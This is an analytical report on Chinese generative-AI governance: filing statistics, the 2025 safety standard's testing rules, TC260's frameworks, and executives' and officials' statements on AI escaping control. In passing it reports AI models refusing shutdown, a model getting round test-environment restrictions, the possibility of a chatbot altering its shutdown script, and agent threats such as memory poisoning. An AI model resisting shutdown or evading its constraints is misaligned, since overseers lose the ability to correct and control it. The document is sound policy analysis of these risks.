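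By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 applications. These are the latest figures, from the Cyberspace Administration of China's 20 November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier totals below come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the 2024 figures are calculated from MLex's totals.

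| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Companies filed 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The pace rose during the year. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports 48 new filings for January and February, and the CAC counted 133 for September and October. Three of those 133 run on phones, and one is for "anthropomorphic interaction", in which an AI behaves like a person. The CAC had brought in separate rules for such services in July.

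The content of the assessment predates the Framework. TC260 first set it out in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document dated 29 February 2024, which SESEC describes as a clear standard for the assessment in Article 17 of the Interim Measures. In April 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation published a national standard based on it, also titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). This standard is recommended, but it was written to support filing and registration, so a company that ignores it risks having its filing or registration refused.

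Suppose a start-up wants to launch a chatbot that helps office workers write letters, using a model it trained itself. Under the 2025 standard it would have to do the following, among other things:

- **Check the training data.** It samples each source before collecting anything and rejects the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be clean.
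- **Test the answers.** It builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31.
- **Test the refusals.** It needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The second set covers subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so the chatbot can't pass by refusing everything that sounds political.
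- **Keep a list of banned words.** The list has at least 10,000 keywords, and the start-up updates it every week.

Eight of the 31 risks concern "socialist core values", beginning with incitement to overthrow the socialist system. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are harms to other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The start-up needs at least 50 questions for each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 for each of the others.

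None of the 31 listed risks is loss of control. A chatbot that altered its own shutdown script could still get full marks, because testers look only at its written answers. A chatbot could also pass if 100 of 1,000 sampled answers contained one of the listed risks.

The 2024 document, released six months before the first Framework, mentioned loss of control at least indirectly. TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that may be able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, and selfmodify", and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard has no such passage in its requirements or its list of risks, although TC260 was giving self-replicating AI more space in the Framework. The drafters may have cut the passage because a tester can easily measure the share of clean answers but can't check whether a company is being cautious.

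Enforcement also concentrates on content. The law firm Merits & Tree reports in its *人工智能月刊* (2026) that the first phase of a CAC campaign against abuses in AI applications dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. The CAC's lists contain only a fraction as many services and applications, so many of the products may never have gone through either procedure.

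### Two risks followed through the documents

Labelling of AI-generated content looks like the Framework's biggest success. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), a mandatory standard, was issued on 28 February 2025, less than six months after TC260 warned about unlabelled output in version 1.0, and took effect on 1 September. It covers explicit labels (显式标识), which people can see or hear, and implicit labels (隐式标识), which are hidden in the file's data.

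But the duty to label is older than the Framework. China's rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-made text, voices, images and virtual people, took effect in January 2023 and required labels on content that might mislead the public. The law firm Han Kun, in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), describes authenticity as the focus of those rules. The Framework repeated a concern that regulators had acted on 20 months earlier, and the 2025 standard specified how to label. A company that writes about its labels in 2026 is describing a legal duty, so its wording is not evidence that it follows the Framework.

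Human control over AI took a different route. Here TC260 had only a vague warning before the Framework, and the practical measures came afterwards:

| Date | Text | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Technical document on generative AI | Caution towards AI that may deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself |
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | AI may attempt "to seize control from humans" |
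| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Humans keep the final decision, with "circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations" |
| January 2026 | Draft general guide | "One-click takeover, version rollback, emergency shutdown" (一键接管、版本回退、紧急关停) for extreme situations |
| June 2026 | Draft guide for health care | Physicians remain the decision-makers |

The third and fourth rows are strongly linked, because the guide cites Framework 2.0 by name and repeats both the "one-click" control and the "extreme situations". The English wording of Framework 2.0 comes from Sheehan and Singer. The guide's basic principles include keeping ultimate control in human hands so that AI applications do not break away from it. For machines that work near people, the guide calls for a manual off switch so that they can be stopped if they go out of control.

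The last row is weaker evidence. LexisNexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) summarises the health care draft, under which doctors make the medical decisions. This fits the Framework's principle that humans have the final say, but health officials had reasons to want a doctor in charge that were independent of TC260's work on AI.

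By 2026 TC260 had turned a warning about AI seizing power into a request for an off switch. An off switch is a suitable subject for a standard because engineers can install it and inspectors can test it. But the general guide was a draft for comment, and the 2025 registration standard has no comparable test. The measures for human control, which came largely from the Framework, remain voluntary in these texts. The labelling rule is binding, but it did not start with the Framework.

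### What registration makes companies write

A registered company produces many safety documents that few outsiders see. Under the 2025 standard, the letter-writing start-up would keep records of its checks on data sources, contracts for purchased data, and proof that users agreed to let it train on their conversations. It would also keep its rules for data labelers and its criteria for judging answers to test questions. Assessors then sample the files. For example, they read at least 10 percent of the records on data sources and interview the person in charge of intellectual property.

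The public sees a smaller set of statements. The start-up has to tell users whom the chatbot is for, what its limits are, what personal information it collects and, in outline, which models and algorithms it uses. It must also explain how users can stop it from training on their conversations, which should take no more than four clicks if the option is in a menu. The CAC notice also requires an application already online to display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number.

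These statements follow the standard closely, so they reveal little about what the company's engineers worry about. The same is true of the earlier example, in which a company says it checks components for vulnerabilities and backdoors. The standard requires regular audits of development frameworks and code and regular checks of the model for backdoors, so any company with a registered chatbot should be able to say the same.

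The invented sentences below show how far a reader can separate required wording from chosen wording.

| Sentence in a company document | Required or chosen? |
|---|---|
| "This service is for adults who need help with office letters." | Required for a public service |
| "We audit open-source code for vulnerabilities." | The audit is required, but telling the public is a choice |
| "We sort risks into inherent, application and derivative." | Chosen, perhaps because the draft guide recommends it |
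| "We monitor risks, issue warnings and have an emergency plan." | Unclear |
| "We tested whether our model would copy itself to another computer." | Chosen |

The fourth sentence has too many possible sources for its origin to be clear. It resembles the series that passed from Xi's speeches to the Framework. The draft guide calls for organisations to have plans for monitoring, warning and emergency response, and refers them to a separate TC260 guide on emergencies. According to *Frontier Safety Policies*, that guide, issued in September 2025, covers ten categories of incident at four levels of severity. A careful engineer might also have written the sentence without reading any of these texts.

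Stock exchanges also require companies that sell shares to tell investors what could damage their business. A prospectus may therefore warn that regulators could reject a model or that its false answers could lead to lawsuits. Lawyers write these warnings to protect the company from shareholder claims, so a prospectus warning about loss of control would be weaker evidence of the engineers' views than the same warning in a technical paper.

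### What companies write or test by choice

*Frontier Safety Policies* cites a report that DeepSeek tested its models for frontier risks, including self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but did not publish the results. The 2025 standard does not require a self-replication test, so DeepSeek seems to have chosen to run one. If the report is accurate, someone who read only DeepSeek's required disclosures would underestimate the company's interest in loss of control. But without the results, nobody outside the company can tell how hard the tests were or whether the models passed.

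In July 2025, China Unicom, Huawei, Baidu, 360 and four other firms published a joint white paper, *人工智能安全治理白皮书（2025）*, with three universities and a research centre. Its title shares the phrase 人工智能安全治理 ("AI safety governance") with the Framework, published ten months earlier. This is weak evidence that the white paper echoes the Framework, because the phrase is a natural name for the subject and CAICT also uses it in the title of its own report. Any wording in the white paper that resembles the Framework is also hard to attribute, because it could have come from a company such as Huawei or a university such as Zhejiang University.

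The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) is a more recent joint text, written for Chinese and foreign readers. It is addressed to governments, international organisations, companies and researchers. Its experts and contributors include employees of Alibaba Cloud, Ant, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and 360, along with people from foreign universities and safety organisations. The writing group came from two Chinese universities, a Beijing safety institute and the conference's staff.

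These writers did not organise their risks by TC260's three classes. They used five areas of harm:

- misuse and crime
- the integrity of information
- critical systems
- effects on society and on how people think
- catastrophic and existential risks

The last area includes loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception and self-replication. The document describes the first three areas as more pressing because their harms are already occurring, and says that the conditions that could set off a catastrophe are still poorly understood.

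For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, the report goes further than the Chinese companies' Safety Commitments by calling for tests of dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance. It also calls on developers to keep options for "human takeover, reduced functionality, rollback and shutdown". TC260's January guide lists the same measures in the same order, except for reduced functionality. The list may come from the guide, though each item is a common safety measure.

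None of this binds the companies. The report states that it does not represent any institution's position, and its list of contributors includes people who only sent comments. An Alibaba employee who approved of thresholds may have had no authority to commit Alibaba to them.

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit that works on AI models, and Concordia AI published a more detailed text, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. *Frontier Safety Policies* describes its "yellow lines" and "red lines" for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Yellow lines serve as early warnings, and red lines mark unacceptable risk. A model that crosses a red line can face limits on further development or release. The framework is much closer to the foreign companies' safety frameworks than to TC260's catalogue, and the two organisations wrote it as an example for developers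 to adopt.

| Text | Main readers | How it sorts risks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required notices to users | Users and regulators | No classes required | Not required |
| DeepSeek's reported tests | Not published | Not published | Self-replication tested |
| World Internet Conference report | Governments, companies and researchers, in China and abroad | Five areas of harm | Yes, as a catastrophic risk |
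| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework | Model developers | Yellow and red lines | Yes, with thresholds |

Loss of control is more likely to appear in texts for researchers and foreign readers than in anything a company has to write for registration. Bao Chenfu of Baidu, and Peng Tao and Shen Juncheng of MiniMax, contributed to the World Internet Conference report and are also named among the main drafters of the 2025 registration standard, which lists both companies as drafting organisations. It would therefore be too simple to treat the voluntary texts as the companies' views and the required ones as the state's.

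## What executives say about AI escaping control

Company leaders also talk about AI's dangers at conferences, in interviews and in investor meetings. No standard governs what they say there, although officials, customers and shareholders may be listening. Some repeat official phrases, while others look forward to AI that builds its own successor, a prospect that TC260 wants people to be vigilant about.

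### Remarks from before the Framework

Executives were discussing control over AI years before TC260 published Framework 1.0 in September 2024. In May 2018, Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said at a big-data expo in Guiyang that the highest principle of AI ethics was for AI to be safe and controllable (安全可控). He may have been echoing a similar stock phrase in the state's 2017 development plan.

Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, dismissed the idea that machines could control people when he appeared on stage with Elon Musk at WAIC in August 2019.

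Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, came much closer to what TC260 later wrote. At a digital security forum in March 2023, he predicted that large models would become conscious within a few generations and might upgrade themselves, which would create security challenges nobody could foresee. TC260's sentence about a self-aware AI that copies itself appeared 18 months later, so Zhou can't have been echoing it. He probably wasn't its source either, because ChatGPT had come out four months before he spoke and people around the world were discussing the same scenario.

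That month an open letter from abroad called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Zhou opposed a pause and argued that not developing AI was the greatest insecurity. His company sold security software and was building its own model, so he had commercial reasons both to describe AI as dangerous and to keep developing it.

### Twenty-seven statements from the day of Xi's keynote

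On 17 July 2026, a few hours after Xi asked governments to keep AI "always under human control", the business news outlet Yicai published *30位企业家致WAIC* (彭, 宁 and colleagues, 2026), a collection of company statements presented as executives' hopes for China's AI development. The headline refers to 30 entrepreneurs, but the article contains 27 statements, including one from Zhipu as a company. The table shows how many of the 27 use each expression.

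| Expression | Statements |
|---|---|
| 安全, "safety" or "security" | 4 |
| 风险, "risk" | 1 |
| 失控, "loss of control" | 0 |
| 治理, "governance" of AI | 5 |
| 智能伙伴, "intelligent partners", from the conference theme | 5 |
| 向善, "for good" | 4 |
| 新质生产力, "new quality productive forces", a Party phrase for high-tech growth | 4 |
| 十五五, the 15th Five-Year Plan | 2 |
| 自主可控, "self-reliant and controllable" | 1 |

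Fifteen statements contain at least one of the six official phrases ("governance" and those listed below it). If we exclude the conference theme, which speakers might mention out of politeness, the number is 13. So the executives used official language freely, but mostly the parts about growth and cooperation.

The only speaker to use the word "controllable" was Yu Enyuan of Neolix, which makes driverless delivery vans. He used it to mean that he wanted a Chinese industry that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. Xi had used the word in the same sense when talking about chips in April 2025.

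The four statements on safety are about quite different things:

- Zhipu said that real safety comes from openness.
- Yang Zaifei of the software company Haizhi called accuracy and safety a line that AI must not cross in finance, energy and manufacturing.
- Li Tong of the robot maker Keenon asked for a safety assessment framework for humanoid robots, under the World AI Cooperation Organization, and for Chinese safety standards that robots must meet before they enter particular settings.
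- Zhen Lixin of INTSIG, which makes text-recognition software, described secure local operations that comply with each region's data rules.

None of the 27 statements describes an AI acting against its operators. Yang, Li and Zhen were talking about unreliable products, accidents or leaked data. One start-up founder, Jiang Xu, mentioned "alignment" (对齐), but he listed it as a stage in building robots, between pre-training and deployment, and gave no sign that he meant it as a safeguard.

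This sample is small and strongly biased. Executives who describe their hopes for an industry are unlikely to bring up its dangers. Yicai's reporters chose the speakers and presumably shortened what they said. Many speakers represent companies that make robots or industrial software, and two represent the cosmetics company L'Oréal and the drug developer Insilico. Nobody spoke for DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, Baidu, Moonshot, MiniMax, 360 or Unitree.

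Xi spoke in the morning and the article appeared at 14:10, so some companies had probably written their statements before they heard him. The absence of "always under human control" from their statements doesn't mean that they ignored or rejected his words. Asking the leaders of the main model developers about risk a month later would be a fairer test.

### AI that improves itself, as a goal

At Alibaba's cloud conference in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025, the company's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described human-level AI as only a starting point. He presented a superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass people as Alibaba's final aim. Nine days earlier, TC260 had published Framework 2.0, which lists something very close to this as a danger. In the framework, a sudden leap in AI's intelligence sets off the loss of control.

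Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, described a similar path to potential investors at a closed-door meeting in May 2026. A transcript leaked in July, but DeepSeek did not officially confirm that it was genuine, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026). Huxiu's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”* (2026) prints a version transcribed by software and tidied up by AI, and warns that names, numbers and phrasing may be wrong. The transcript is therefore better evidence of his general argument than of his exact words.

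In that version, Liang compares progress in AI to a staircase. Developers have already taught models to reason step by step and are now working on agents. The next step is continual learning, which would let a model learn a job over weeks, as a new employee does. After that, models would gradually reach a "singularity" (奇点) at which they improve themselves. Robots come last in this order, which Liang prefers because it is cheaper and easier.

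Liang expects a gradual process, not the sudden leap described in Framework 2.0, the current version when he spoke. A gradual process would give people more time to notice a problem and step in, but they could also get used to each small loss of control. Liang doesn't seem to have discussed either possibility, since ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that the dangers of such AI never came up in the four-hour conversation.

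The next public example comes from Wang Xingxing, founder of the humanoid robot maker Unitree, who spoke at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 4 November 2026. According to *AI，让人类更轻松更安全* (2026), a report in the provincial newspaper *Zhejiang Daily* (浙江日报), he said that some leading model companies around the world already ran a closed loop in which models generate data, train on it and improve, while people only score the results. According to the report, this is the main reason top models now improve every month, and Unitree began working on "self-evolution" (自进化) a few months earlier.

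Wang's description is similar to the "self-accelerating" trend that TC260 warned about in Framework 3.0 seven weeks earlier. In the newspaper's account, Wang treats it as a way to move faster, and only an unnamed industry insider expresses a reservation, saying that self-evolution behind closed doors won't achieve much. Twelve days later, *Qiushi* published its warning about an "intelligence explosion".

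Liang spoke of "self-iteration" (自我迭代) and Wang of "self-evolution" rather than using the usual translation of "recursive self-improvement". *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many in the West underestimate how far Chinese work on self-improving AI has advanced, partly because Chinese researchers use other terms for it. A search of executives' speeches for 失控 ("loss of control") would miss all three men, because they describe self-improvement without calling it a danger.

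### Jobs, and a wider meaning of human control

At least one company researcher has gone further than the state in warning about job losses. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told the Wuzhen conference in November 2025 that he was optimistic about AI but pessimistic about its effect on society. He expected AI to start displacing workers within five to ten years. He said it could take over most of the remaining work within ten to twenty years, and that technology companies would then have to act as society's defenders.

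TC260 had warned two months earlier of falling demand for labour. Chen gave a stronger warning at a state-run conference, adding a timetable and extending the predicted loss to nearly all work.

A year later in Wuzhen, Xu Ran, the chief executive of the online retailer JD.com, discussed the same problem from a manager's perspective. *Zhejiang Daily* reports that JD has more than 900,000 employees, nearly 700,000 of them in front-line logistics. Xu used the word "replace", but also described how the company is retraining people. JD designs its delivery drones and driverless vans in modules so that couriers can learn to monitor and repair them after brief training, and its call-centre staff can become AI trainers. The newspaper's account doesn't include figures for how many workers had moved into these roles, so the programme could be large or mainly symbolic.

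Other speakers talked about keeping people at the centre. Xi Dan, a senior vice president of Tencent, called people the measure of AI's development and repeated the company's slogan, "tech for good" (科技向善). Tencent made the slogan part of its mission in 2019, four years before China's diplomats used the similar phrase "AI for good" in the Global AI Governance Initiative, so the company wasn't echoing the Initiative. The state may not have copied Tencent either, because its phrase could have come from the UN's AI for Good summit. Chen Rui, who runs the video site Bilibili, argued that people would always lead the creation of the best content.

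These remarks seem relevant to AI escaping control only if control means more than the ability to stop a machine. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* discusses an essay, published in the Party's top theory journal the day before Xi's keynote, that leans towards a wider idea of human control, one that includes preserving people's judgement and power. In that sense, a courier who loses his job to a driverless van, or a writer who lets AI do her thinking, has also lost some control.

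The wider meaning makes it easier for executives to agree with the state. Tencent can promise that AI will help people flourish without testing whether its models resist shutdown. Even if sincere, such a promise gives no information about whether the models could go rogue.

### How the industry answered the calls to slow down

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him.

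Fan Yuan, the chairman of the Chinese cybersecurity company DBAPPSecurity, spoke to Yicai before Amodei's essay came out, for an article published on 11 September. He agreed with Jensen Huang, the head of the American chipmaker Nvidia, that AI's dangers create a market for security products and don't justify a pause. Fan said AI had changed from an assistant that answers questions into a "digital employee" whose mistakes could interrupt a business, lose assets or even cause a safety incident. He expected defenders to use autonomous AI against AI attackers.

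Fan's concerns resemble the entries on agents and AI-assisted cyberattacks in Framework 3.0, which TC260 released three days after his interview. The CAC had already listed risks from agents in its May guidelines, however, and an executive in his business would follow these threats anyway. His remedy is the kind of product his company sells, and it would create a new problem if the defensive AI itself got out of control.

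The best-known response came from Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, at the company's Connect conference in Shanghai on 17 September. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026) quotes him as saying that American developers may perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers "cannot", because the Americans have much more computing power. He added that Chinese developers may need to "speed up their pace" until they "could also feel the risks". He also wanted a balance between developing AI and managing its risks.

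Huawei published its own Chinese record of the session on 5 October. IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026) reports that Xu also said most Chinese models are open and therefore fairly transparent, while perhaps only the makers of American models know how sophisticated those models are. He ended by saying that AI should at least do good and not evil (为善而非作恶). The call for balance is a standard official position. His closing words mean the same as "AI for good" but don't use that set phrase, so he was probably speaking freely.

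The first of the three steps in Xu's argument is the strongest, because American companies do have more computing power. In the leaked transcript, Liang says DeepSeek has about 20,000 chips of the class that leading American companies use, roughly a tenth of what those companies have.

The second step of the argument is that Chinese models are too weak to show the risks that worry American companies. *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) reports that an Oxford researcher agreed. But a month before Xu spoke, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got round the restrictions of a test environment. Chinese developers could therefore already study that danger, though they may not yet see the most serious ones.

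The third step, that Chinese companies should therefore go faster, doesn't follow from the first two. Companies that can't yet see a danger have no reason to speed up until they can. They can also learn from other people's tests, as TC260 did three days earlier when it used industry reports for its examples of models that refused to shut down. Thorbecke likewise calls speeding up the race the wrong answer for both countries.

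Xu also had a commercial interest in the answer, since Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of equipment for training advanced models. Huawei's limited supply complicates that interest, because he said the same day that the company couldn't make enough to meet Chinese demand. Huawei does recognize the dangers of agents. That week it forecast up to 900 billion active agents by 2035 and named agent security and privacy among the crucial technologies.

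IT之家 also reports that Huang told an American audience that nobody in China talks about AI doom. By then, *Qiushi*'s website had published an article that treated loss of control as a real risk.

### How the state answered, and where the answers differ

The state's response was much more hostile. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them, and to stop smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad. Beijing therefore saw the slowdown as tied to measures meant to keep China behind.

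On 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for open and inclusive development of AI "for good and for all". He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance. The same day, Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) reported that Amodei's essay mentioned China 12 times. It quoted the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who called Amodei's rhetoric "inappropriate", "groundless" and "hostile".

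Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published four days later, makes the case at length, arguing that a company that believed in a slowdown would slow down itself. But Anthropic, it says, was preparing to raise $100 billion from a share sale and had committed more than that to Amazon's data centres alone. The article's experts added that strict tests and audits would hurt small competitors more than the leaders. They saw the proposal as an attempt to turn a temporary lead into permanent rules.

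The point about small competitors has some merit, because a large company can more easily pay for compliance. The charge of hypocrisy is weaker, because Amodei asked for a coordinated slowdown, and a company can want everyone to slow down without wanting to do so alone. Yicai similarly argued in its article on the dispute that anyone who slows down alone gives others the advantage. It called for mandatory standards and international coordination, a position closer to Amodei's than to that of Global Times.

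Xu and the state both concluded that China should keep developing AI, but for different reasons. Global Times attributed the American warnings to commercial motives, whereas Xu allowed that American companies might really have noticed something. Xu cited China's open models to explain why the country's progress is easy to see, while the newspaper cited them as evidence that American barriers would fail.

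Xu and Guo answered differently partly because they were asked different questions. Guo was asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security, and could hardly have ignored it. The journalist at Connect asked Xu about the calls to slow down, so Xu could talk about technology and leave Amodei's claim to the diplomats.

The state's statements about AI danger were also mixed. According to The Straits Times, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote on 13 September that advanced American models could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. On 14 September, the day Guo criticised fear-mongering, TC260 released Framework 3.0, which includes passages on deceptive models and self-accelerating progress.

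Officials can therefore reject Amodei's plan and still share some of his worries. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI sees "more common ground than people might assume" between them. In the same article, the analyst Lian Jye Su doubts that China would ever accept a pause shaped by American companies, because it regards AI as a core part of its sovereignty. The two views are compatible, since China might accept a limit it had helped to write.

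### Why executives repeat, avoid or exceed the official wording

The table sets the clearest remarks beside the nearest state wording.

| Speaker | Date and audience | Remark | Nearest state wording | State first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Li, Baidu | May 2018, industry expo | AI must be safe and controllable | "Safe, reliable and controllable" | Yes, in 2017 |
| Zhou Hongyi, 360 | March 2023, security forum | Models may become conscious and upgrade themselves | AI seizes control, Framework 1.0 | No |
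| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | September 2025, company conference | Self-improving superintelligence is the goal | Sudden leap in intelligence, Framework 2.0 | Yes, by nine days |
| Chen Deli, DeepSeek | November 2025, state-run conference | AI may take over most work | Falling demand for labour, Framework 2.0 | Yes, but milder |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | May 2026, investors | Models will improve themselves | Self-accelerating trend, Framework 3.0 | No |
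| Li Tong, Keenon | July 2026, business press | Humanoid robots need safety assessments | Embodied AI, Framework 3.0 | No |
| Fan Yuan, DBAPPSecurity | September 2026, business press | Agents' mistakes can cause serious harm | CAC guidelines on agents | Yes, in May 2026 |
| Eric Xu, Huawei | September 2026, journalists | Balance development and risk | Party pairing of development and safety | Yes |
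| Wang Xingxing, Unitree | November 2026, state-run conference | Models train themselves and people score the results | Self-accelerating trend, Framework 3.0 | Yes, by seven weeks |
| Xi Dan, Tencent | November 2026, state-run conference | "Tech for good" | "AI for good", 2023 | No |

State wording preceded the executive's remark in six of the ten cases, but only Li's and Xu's remarks look much like echoes of it, though both used very common phrases. Wu and Wang spoke after TC260 had addressed the same development, but took the opposite attitude to it.

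Political caution explains less of this than one might expect. ChinaTalk reports that Liang told the investors DeepSeek could get some "noncompliant chips". That was far more sensitive than saying AI might be dangerous, so fear of officials probably didn't keep him from discussing the risks. Wang talked about self-evolution on a state-run stage. On the same day as his remarks on risk, Xu said all entrepreneurs wanted the American and Chinese governments to stay out of the market, according to *AI危機丨華為:中國發展水平不足以遭遇類似美國前沿風險*, a report in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞.

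Caution may have more effect on what executives say about the slowdown. By 17 September, a Chinese executive who endorsed it would have contradicted the Foreign Ministry and sided with Amodei, who wanted to cut off China's access to chips. Executives who privately supported a slowdown could have stayed silent for that reason, so the lack of public support in China is poor evidence of what executives believe.

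Liang's warnings differ by audience. Thorbecke reports that a recent DeepSeek paper, with Liang among its authors, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". That warning was for engineers, and Liang apparently gave none to investors. The contrast may be smaller than it looks, since "untrustworthy" could describe an agent that makes careless mistakes as well as one that deceives people.

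Founders who are raising money may keep quiet about the dangers of AI because they want to talk to investors about success. But Thorbecke also notes that Anthropic warned investors about "existential" dangers in the prospectus for its share sale. A prospectus is a legal document, though, so it's not exactly comparable to a private meeting.

Liang may also not be very worried. ChinaTalk suggests he thinks so much work remains that panic would be premature, and adds that a company that is behind has an interest in hoping the race is far from over. Xu's remarks fit this explanation too. Both men could sincerely think the serious dangers come from models China can't yet build, and both would benefit if others thought so.

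It is easiest to tell that executives believe what they say when it doesn't help their business. Chen's warning about jobs is the best example. It could only make DeepSeek's products less welcome, and TC260's milder sentence would have been enough if he had just wanted to sound responsible. Six months later, DeepSeek's chief executive spent four hours talking to investors about the same technology and, according to ChinaTalk, did not discuss its dangers.

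## What companies and foreign research put into the state's texts

Company staff join drafting groups, comment on drafts and write papers with universities that advise the government. This work can influence official wording more directly than executives' speeches do. Foreign researchers have fewer ways to influence the wording, but some of the most striking passages in Framework 3.0 describe experiments done abroad.

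### Companies on the drafting lists

According to Sheehan and Singer, Alibaba and Huawei appear in the acknowledgements of Framework 2.0, which TC260 released jointly with China's computer emergency response centre. Lin writes that the government drafted the framework with "leading enterprises", among others. Version 3.0 also has acknowledgements, but TC260 names no company in the preface.

An acknowledgement doesn't show what a company contributed. Companies have a more regular say through seats in TC260's working groups, where members discuss draft standards before the public sees them. The committee also advertises for drafters, as it did for the standard on risk grading. Work on standards may benefit a company more than a sentence in the Framework. For example, if the drafters decide that human supervision lowers a system's risk grade, every company that sells supervised assistants saves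 money.

Companies can also contribute to the state's texts through industry associations. Tang Ning, a standing director of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, told CCTV News after the release of version 3.0 that these associations could pool the expertise of security vendors and their customers to write association standards, and even industry and national ones.

In July 2024, two months before Framework 1.0 came out, Huawei and the research institutes of Alibaba, Tencent and SenseTime launched an AI safety network with universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a Shanghai district government. In the network's founding text, *西岸对话* ("West Bund Dialogue", 2024), the members promised to help produce safety governance frameworks or tools. TC260 was probably well into drafting Framework 1.0 by then, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the network influenced it.

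The clearest known case of a company changing official wording is older than the Framework. In 2020, Tencent's researchers promoted the term "deep synthesis" (深度合成) as a neutral name for what most people called deepfakes, and the CAC later put it in the title of its rules on AI-made content. Matt Sheehan describes the case in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), which works back from finished rules to the papers and debates behind them.

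The phrase is much better evidence than a list of acknowledgements that Tencent influenced the CAC's text. Tencent used it first, it is unusual, and most foreign texts used a different word, so Tencent and the CAC probably did not take it from a common source. Tencent had limited success, though, because the CAC adopted the friendlier name but still required companies to label content that might mislead the public.

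*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) cites Sheehan's view that bureaucrats, academics, corporations, start-ups and think tanks all take part in making Chinese AI rules. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) describes influence in the other direction, with non-binding guidelines bringing companies' practices into line with the state's aims. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can help write a guideline and later adjust its products to it.

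### Who wrote about agents first?

The entries on AI agents in version 3.0 are a good place to look for company influence because most of them were new. In September 2025, during the cybersecurity week when TC260 released version 2.0, China Telecom, Huawei, Ant and several partners published a white paper on agent security. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025) describes that paper as a comprehensive overview of the risks agents face, with proposals for governing them. A year later, version 3.0 had four entries and a long appendix on agents. Huawei and Ant had also helped draft TC260's January 2026 guide on the safe use of AI, so they had access to the committee as well as relevant material.

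But a research institute of China's police ministry was also among the white paper's partners, so the white paper isn't purely a company text. The CAC also had its own documents, including its guidelines of May 2026. *AI Under Heaven—01* reports another, a "Global Cooperation Initiative" in which the CAC called for a security framework covering an agent's entire life cycle.

TC260's entries on agents may also draw on a foreign source. In February 2025 OWASP, an international non-profit that works on software security, published a list of threats to agents that includes memory poisoning, identity spoofing, privilege compromise and resource overload. TC260's entries contain close Chinese equivalents of all four. Resource overload (资源过载) is the strongest sign of a link, because it isn't an obvious item to put next to hijacked tools. Chinese engineers follow OWASP's lists closely, so a company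 may well have brought the terms into the drafting group, but a university or the police institute could also have done so. The contents of the entries therefore seem to come from a common source.

### The draft by Alibaba and Tsinghua

Alibaba's own policy wishes are easier to see in *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI governance and the Chinese plan"), a paper it wrote with Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. Two of the four authors, Gu Dengchen and Liu Ming, worked for Alibaba and the other two for Tsinghua. The paper is an undated draft for comment. It mentions a UN resolution of July 2024 and a UN report expected "this September", so it was written that summer, while TC260 was finishing Framework 1.0. It does not mention the Framework.

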